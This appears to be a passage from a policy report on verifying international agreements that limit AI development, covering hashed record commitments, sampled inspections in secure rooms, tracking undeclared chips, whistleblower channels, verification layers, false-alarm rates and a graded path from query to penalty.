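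A company that chooses its own sample could leave out awkward projects, and one that learns the sample in advance could rewrite those records. Someone else therefore has to choose the sample, after the company has locked its records so that it cannot change them.

### Committing to records without revealing them

A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash.

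*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) suggests using hashes in talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, which North Korea feared would serve as a list of targets. North Korea could instead commit to a full declaration by handing over its hash, a single number, and then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks advanced.

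An AI developer could commit to its records in much the same way:

1. Every day the company writes a record of each job, with the chips, hours, purpose and code. It adds a long random number to each record, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess against the hash.
2. It hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single top hash is left.
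3. It sends the top hash to the inspectorate and keeps the records. If it later alters any record, the top hash will no longer match.
4. The inspectorate draws some record numbers at random.
5. The company brings those records to a secure room on its own premises, where the computers have no connection to outside networks. With each record it supplies the neighbouring hashes that the computers need to recalculate the top hash. For a million records, that takes only 20 hashes per record.
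6. The computers check the result against the top hash from step 3, compare the record with other evidence, and repeat part of the work if necessary.
7. Only the finding leaves the room. A rival learns whether the sampled work kept to the rule, but sees neither the code nor the data.

A matching hash shows that the company has not changed a record since it sent the top hash, but the record may have been false from the start. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes collecting evidence from the machines themselves. Simple devices on the cables would hash the data entering and leaving each group of servers. The company would then have to explain that traffic, not just the jobs it chose to write down.

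Two rival governments would also have to trust the computers in the secure room. Cankaya thinks they will rarely trust the same advanced chip, so each would bring its own. A finding would leave the room only if both computers agreed, and the company would see every message on its way out. The two sides would need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass fibres that copy a signal. Cankaya presents this as a working draft and invites specialists to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

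Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and a rival that could ask unlimited questions might gradually piece together a secret. The agreement should therefore specify the questions and limit their number.

Hashes can also help test whether a declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and give each its own entry, which either describes a site or states that there is none. If the United States suspects a certain place, North Korea has to open the entry for that place, while the others stay secret. If the entry describes a site, inspectors can visit it later in the normal way, and if it states that there is none, they make a special inspection at once. A register of military data centres could work the same way.

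### Looking for undeclared chips

Finding a hidden facility still requires someone to suspect the right place. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most concentrate on monitoring known facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability falls. Satellites may miss data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

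Public information also leaves large gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the sites of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Governments should be able to do better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not demand records.

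In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas developers may learn to spread a training run over many small data centres. Governments can track new chips using the balance of production, trade and stocks described earlier. If this works, they have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins, so the first chip register deserves a large part of the effort.

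Some research needs so few chips that no register will cover it. Scher cites an estimate that developers found around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Many ideas that work at this scale fail in larger models, so researchers eventually need bigger experiments, which are easier to notice. Until then, people will probably provide the best evidence of forbidden research.

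### Staff as a source of evidence

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without the staff who build and maintain the data centres. Suppose that 100 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

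1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

With ten people, the chance is less than 10 percent. The real chance may be even lower, because a company or government would choose loyal staff for secret work. AI will also reduce the number of people such a project needs.

Potential whistleblowers must be able to reach inspectors without their employer noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send its relevant employees to an office the inspectorate controls, for visits of equal length, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. During these visits, employees could also read what the company has declared about their own work. An engineer who has never heard of a secret project may still know that a team used twice as many chips as the company declared.

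Rewarding whistleblowers can help, but the inspectorate should pay only when other evidence confirms a report, or it will encourage false accusations. Scher notes that the American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Under a treaty, an employee may have to accuse a government, and the employment laws discussed earlier offer little protection to someone who does. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the organisation is doing no forbidden research, which would give each of them a reason to ask questions before signing.

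Inspectors can also interview staff who have not come forward, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation, though they may be unable to share what they find.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
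|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Chips sign records of what they have run | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| **Physical sensors** | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Meters exist; the analysis and trusted computers need development |
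| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations | Could start now |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff | Could start now |
| **National intelligence** | States use spies, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Available now |

Security features in the chips would give the most precise record, but they are the hardest to fix. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in such features across its own and AMD's products. Designers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

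Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but the three available now all depend to some extent on somebody talking or being careless. A small, loyal and well-guarded team might defeat all three at once, so they probably offer less protection than three independent checks would.

Opinions differ on how much anyone can verify today. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that verifiers can check now or soon. Much of the difference comes from Harack and colleagues' deliberate worst-case assumptions, which include training spread over many small sites and rules that cover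 secret military work. A national regulator that can enter a company's buildings and demand its documents has a much easier task.

Scher and Thiergart argue that access of this kind can often replace missing technology. One method they favour is slowing the links between groups of chips, so that each group can serve customers but cannot efficiently join the others in a large training run. Inspectors would have to visit and check the equipment but would not need to read any code. Lifland and colleagues likewise rely on outside auditors with extensive access to the companies to enforce their limits on research compute.

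### What to do about false alarms

Suppose that an agreement covers 200 data centres, and that a monthly check wrongly reports a problem 1 percent of the time. Even if every site is honest, there will be

200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24

false alarms a year. Now suppose that one site is cheating and the check catches it in 80 percent of months. An average month then brings 0.8 true alarms and about two false ones, so only 29 percent of the alarms are genuine.

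False accusations can destroy an agreement, but Cankaya also warns that if governments get used to faults in the technology, a cheater can pass off a real violation as a technical fault.

A second check before anyone makes an accusation would prevent most false accusations. If it also has a 1 percent error rate and its errors have different causes from the first check's, honest sites will fail both checks only about once in four years. If the second check also catches the cheater 80 percent of the time, the two checks together have a 64 percent chance of catching the cheater each month and an 87 percent chance within two months. But a faulty meter will give the same wrong reading twice, so the second check should use another method. After a suspicious power reading, for instance, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work.

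The inspectorate should also keep a record of alarms that seemed harmless. If the errors are unrelated, an honest site has about one chance in 5,000 of setting off three or more false alarms in a year. Three alarms at one site in a year therefore point to a broken instrument or a violation, even if the operator had a plausible explanation each time.

### From a query to a penalty

A graded response lets the inspectorate take every alarm seriously without treating it as proof. Baker and colleagues suggest moving from requests for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause in the use of the chips and partial penalties. An agreement could turn this into fixed steps:

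| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | The inspectorate asks for an explanation in private | Inspectorate staff |
| **Deadline** | The party has to answer by a fixed date, and can ask for help | The agreement sets the date in advance |
| **Inspection** | Inspectors visit, draw a larger sample and interview staff | Head of the inspectorate |
| **Presumption of breach** | A party that refuses access or gives no credible answer counts as having broken the limit until it shows otherwise | Independent panel |
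| **Penalty** | A company pays a fine; a country loses access to new chips | A court for companies, the member states for governments |
| **Suspension** | Other parties suspend some of their own duties | Each party, within limits set by the agreement |

The first query should be private, so that an unproven accusation does not lead rivals to resume training. If the party has no answer, the inspectorate should inform the other governments.

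The deadline depends on how much harm a party can do before it expires. Thirty days may be reasonable for a late report under a yearly cap on research compute. Under a moratorium it would be far too long, since the 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The party would have to switch off the suspicious chips until it had answered. Baker and colleagues would reserve such a pause for extreme cases because of the cost. At the $2 an hour they assume for an H100, three idle days at this site would cost $1.44 million. Parties could accept that if pauses were rare and the agreement provided compensation for innocent parties. Keeping pauses rare is another reason to make a second check first.

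Without the presumption of breach, a guilty party would do better by keeping inspectors out than by letting them in. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where others can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation. A treaty can adopt this presumption more easily than criminal law can, since a prosecutor normally has to prove guilt. A national law could instead make the refusal itself an offence, with a fine at least as large as the one for exceeding the cap.

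Before presuming a breach, the panel has to determine whether a party is unable or unwilling to report. The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee does this partly by working out a timetable with the country. A party that lacks capacity will usually admit the problem early, accept help and let inspectors see what records it has. A party that is evading the rule is more likely to refuse help, miss a second deadline, or claim not to have figures it uses for its own bills.

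The direction of the errors also helps show whether they were deliberate. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a party look worse than it is. If eight unrelated honest mistakes were each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all eight would make the party look better is 1 in 256.

When a company breaks a treaty limit, the other states also have to judge whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the violation. A government that finds an illegal run and reports it promptly is probably not behind it, but one that should have noticed the run and did not report it may be.

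The body that establishes the facts should not also choose the penalty. The IAEA roughly follows this division, since it reports apparent violations and governments decide how to respond. Competitors should not decide a case alone, because they gain if the accused has to stop work. The accused should not have a veto either. A rule like the World Trade Organization's would prevent a single government from blocking a finding.

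No panel can force the United States or China to pay a penalty, so the last step matters most between them. Under New START, the United States withheld its own data in return, but Russia did not come back into compliance, perhaps because it lost little. An AI agreement could make the response stronger by letting the other parties exceed their limits by as much as the offender appears to have exceeded its own. The offender would gain less of a lead, and the rest of the agreement could remain in force while the parties tried to settle the dispute.
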